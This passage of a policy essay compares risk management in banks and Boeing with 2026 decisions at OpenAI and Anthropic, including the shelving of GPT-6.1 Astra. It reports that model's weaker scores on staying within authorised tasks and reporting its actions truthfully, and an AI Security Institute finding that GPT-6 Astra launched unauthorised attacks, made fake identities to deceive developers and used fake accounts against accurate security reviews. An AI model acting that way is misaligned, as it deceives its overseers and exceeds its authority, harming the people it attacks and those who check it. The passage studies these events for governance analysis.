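The best evidence for these structures comes from banking. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013) ranked American banks by the strength and independence of their risk management. The measures included the chief risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's and how active the board's risk committee was. Banks that ranked higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it.

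The study cannot fully separate the effect of a bank's character from that of its risk-management structure, because a cautious board may both appoint a powerful risk officer and make safer loans. Still, the officer's status and independence, which the study measures, seem to matter more than whether the post exists.

HBOS, a British bank that needed a rescue in 2008, had all three lines of defence. Paul Moore, its head of regulatory risk, said he had warned the board that the bank was growing too fast. HBOS removed him in 2004 and gave the top risk job to a manager from sales, though it denied dismissing him for his warnings. In 2013, a British parliamentary commission concluded that the three-lines model had given banks "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibilities had become blurred, and risk officers lacked the status to challenge the people making money.

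JPMorgan had both risk officers and numerical risk limits when one of its London trading units lost about $6.2 billion in 2012. US Senate investigators found that the unit had breached its risk limits more than 300 times in the first four months of that year. In January, after the unit's trades pushed the bank over one limit, senior managers temporarily raised it. The bank then adopted a new formula that cut the unit's estimated risk by about half, even though the trades were no safer.

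The people responsible at JPMorgan could see the breaches, and they could change both the limit and the way they measured the risk. An AI developer that keeps its risk tolerance private and uses its own risk model could do the same.

Boeing's 737 MAX is a similar warning from aviation. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a fault in the aircraft's new flight-control software, so it put the fault in a less severe category, which allowed a higher probability of failure than the one in a billion set for catastrophic failures. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

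After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It had an independent role, legal authority and an alarming estimate, but did not ground the aircraft until after the second crash. When a Delaware judge allowed shareholders to sue Boeing's directors in 2021, she noted that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety.

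These failures show that a risk officer needs protection from dismissal, and that the people who want to exceed a limit should not control how the company measures compliance with it. The structures may still be useful, because disasters that somebody prevented are harder to find than those that happened.

### OpenAI releases one Astra model and shelves the next

OpenAI made two decisions in September 2026 that seem to conflict. On 3 September, it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 28 September, it confirmed that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. It did not cite the crossing of any new published threshold as a reason.

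The published threshold influenced the first decision. The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI slowed training and strengthened its protections, as its *Safety overview* (2026) describes. It also restricted the model's most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

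The release came less than four weeks after OpenAI first determined that the model might be Critical. That may have been enough time, but the framework sets no maximum probability of harm to compare the result against. A stated tolerance would have required OpenAI to estimate how much risk remained after these changes. OpenAI might still have released the model, given how uncertain such estimates are, but critics would have had a figure to dispute.

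The criterion for GPT-6.1 Astra was its behaviour. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on evaluations of whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and whether it accurately reported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

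The model had also become more persistent, which makes it better at finishing long tasks. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour, and that its own researchers had raised the security concerns. Their warnings evidently reached someone with the power to act, who under OpenAI's rules is the chief executive or a delegate. Jain explained the decision publicly, but her role does not give her the authority to make it.

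OpenAI's published thresholds could hardly have settled the matter. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for loss of control, but OpenAI calls most of them "exploratory". The tiers also describe whether a model can deceive its overseers, whereas the two evaluations measured how it tends to behave.

A stated tolerance could have led to a different result, though not necessarily a safer one. Suppose, with invented figures, that GPT-6 Astra exceeded its authority in 2% of difficult test tasks and GPT-6.1 Astra in 3%. A rule that each model must do at least as well as the last on this test would block GPT-6.1 Astra. A 5% ceiling would allow both models, while a 1% ceiling would block both, including GPT-6 Astra, which is already on sale.

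This last possibility is plausible. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI did release. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often appeared to identify the setting as a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it described as real.

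A comparison with the previous model also ignores how much people use the new one. If a model causes one serious incident per ten million tasks, a billion tasks will produce about 100 incidents. A successor with the same incident rate that does five billion tasks will produce about 500. A tolerance set on the total number of incidents would require that rate to fall as use grew.

OpenAI gave something up by holding the model back. Jackson points out that the news came just before the company's annual developer event, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI planned to keep the same underlying model and correct the faults in later versions, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The decision shows that OpenAI will accept a delay of weeks. It is weak evidence of whether the company would abandon a model that had cost billions of dollars.

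OpenAI also faced pressure to be cautious. It confirmed the decision only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it, and a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump amid demands for more accountability. Caution may have helped the company politically. Jackson doubts that the decision was a publicity stunt, because investors had been reacting badly to news about safety problems.

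Jackson thinks OpenAI was probably right not to release the model, but that no private company should be making that decision. OpenAI could have released it, and its competitors are free to release similar models, whether or not OpenAI has a risk owner.

### Anthropic delays training and pauses releases

Two months later, on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would continue smaller experiments.

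No threshold in Anthropic's policy required the delay. Earlier that month, the company had determined that it met its threshold for automated research, but the measures it plans at that point are logging, security projects and further tests. Amodei's decision went beyond the written policy, so Anthropic could shorten the delay without breaking a rule.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay would therefore do little to slow AI development, but it could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the time to finish protections that would otherwise have come too late.

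A risk tolerance might have made the delay longer, shorter or unnecessary, depending on where it was set and on the risk estimate. It would most clearly have changed the condition for resuming. METR had judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low mainly because their abilities were limited, which could stop being true of a more capable model. Under a tolerance, Anthropic would have to show that its new safeguards could make up for this before it resumed, whereas a date lets it resume in January without showing that.

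Amodei also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. This condition resembles a key control indicator (KCI) because it concerns the quality of safeguards, but it needs a figure. If Anthropic required its filters to block 95% of serious misuse attempts in tests run by outsiders, for example, everyone would know when the pause should end. Without a figure, Anthropic could decide that a modest improvement is enough, and it has a commercial reason to do so.

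As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. An employee or auditor could easily check whether the company had followed this rule, but that check would not show whether 14 days is long enough to find a serious problem.

In all these cases, the companies showed that they could slow down without a numerical tolerance or a full set of ISO roles. Supporters of those measures can reply that the cases depended on leaders who happened to favour caution at the time. We also mainly see the decisions that companies announce, and a manager who overruled a worried adviser and released a model on schedule would have had little reason to tell anyone.

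### Two resignations

Two people who left their companies that autumn were much less reassured. One was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate, not the company's reply. He put the risk of extinction above 10% within a decade but judged the risk from current models to be low. His view shows that someone can accept much of Coxon's concern about the future and still disagree about whether Anthropic's present conduct is dangerous.

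David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra supports the claim that it slows down, but one good decision is not enough to rebut Robinson's complaint about the culture.

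Robinson's complaint matters for the proposed structure because the people who write safety reports do much of the second line's work. If they think managers do not listen, the formal roles may have little effect even if they look sound. Campos and colleagues include culture in their framework for this reason. They want staff to be able to raise concerns without retaliation, and anonymously if necessary. OpenAI lets any employee report a suspected violation of its framework and promises to investigate.

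However, a promise to investigate violations is most useful if the policy is specific enough for someone to show that it was violated. An employee who thinks a company is taking too much risk cannot easily prove it if the policy requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" harm. If the company had promised to keep the yearly chance of a certain disaster below 1% but estimated it at 3%, the employee could take both figures to an auditor or the board. Coxon's and Robinson's criticisms were much broader, and a tolerance might not have satisfied either of them.

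### Paperwork or a visible breach

Both critics and supporters of this kind of risk management fear that companies will fill in registers, appoint officers and carry on as before. Among the supporters, Campos and colleagues warn that without independent checks, the process can become "purely performative". Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want outside experts to audit developers' safety practices, but worry in *Frontier AI Auditing* that audits could become a "checkbox exercise".

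The main reply is that a written limit makes a breach easier to see and a named owner makes it harder for people to shift blame. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that an explicit tolerance also makes it visible when a company weakens its standards. OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra partly supports this. The company had published its Critical threshold, so it had to explain publicly why it was releasing a model that had crossed it.

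JPMorgan's experience counts against the reply, because more than 300 breaches did not stop the trades. A limit seems to need at least two further protections. People outside the business unit must learn of a breach quickly, and someone other than the risk owner must approve any change to the limit or to how risk is measured. An AI company could have its board committee receive the breach reports and approve the changes, and could publish changes to the tolerance within a few days.

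Outside auditors could check whether the company had kept to this. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to internal records and staff, and to examine how a company makes safety decisions as well as how its models perform. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they describe as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception, but this is not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change, since a new model could make a report out of date within weeks.

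OpenAI has begun to give outsiders more access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published on 16 November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover work in a secure environment at OpenAI, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and dispute resolution. Assessors with this access could discover that a safeguard had failed or that a team had ignored a warning, but they could not judge whether OpenAI had exceeded its risk tolerance, because it has not stated one.
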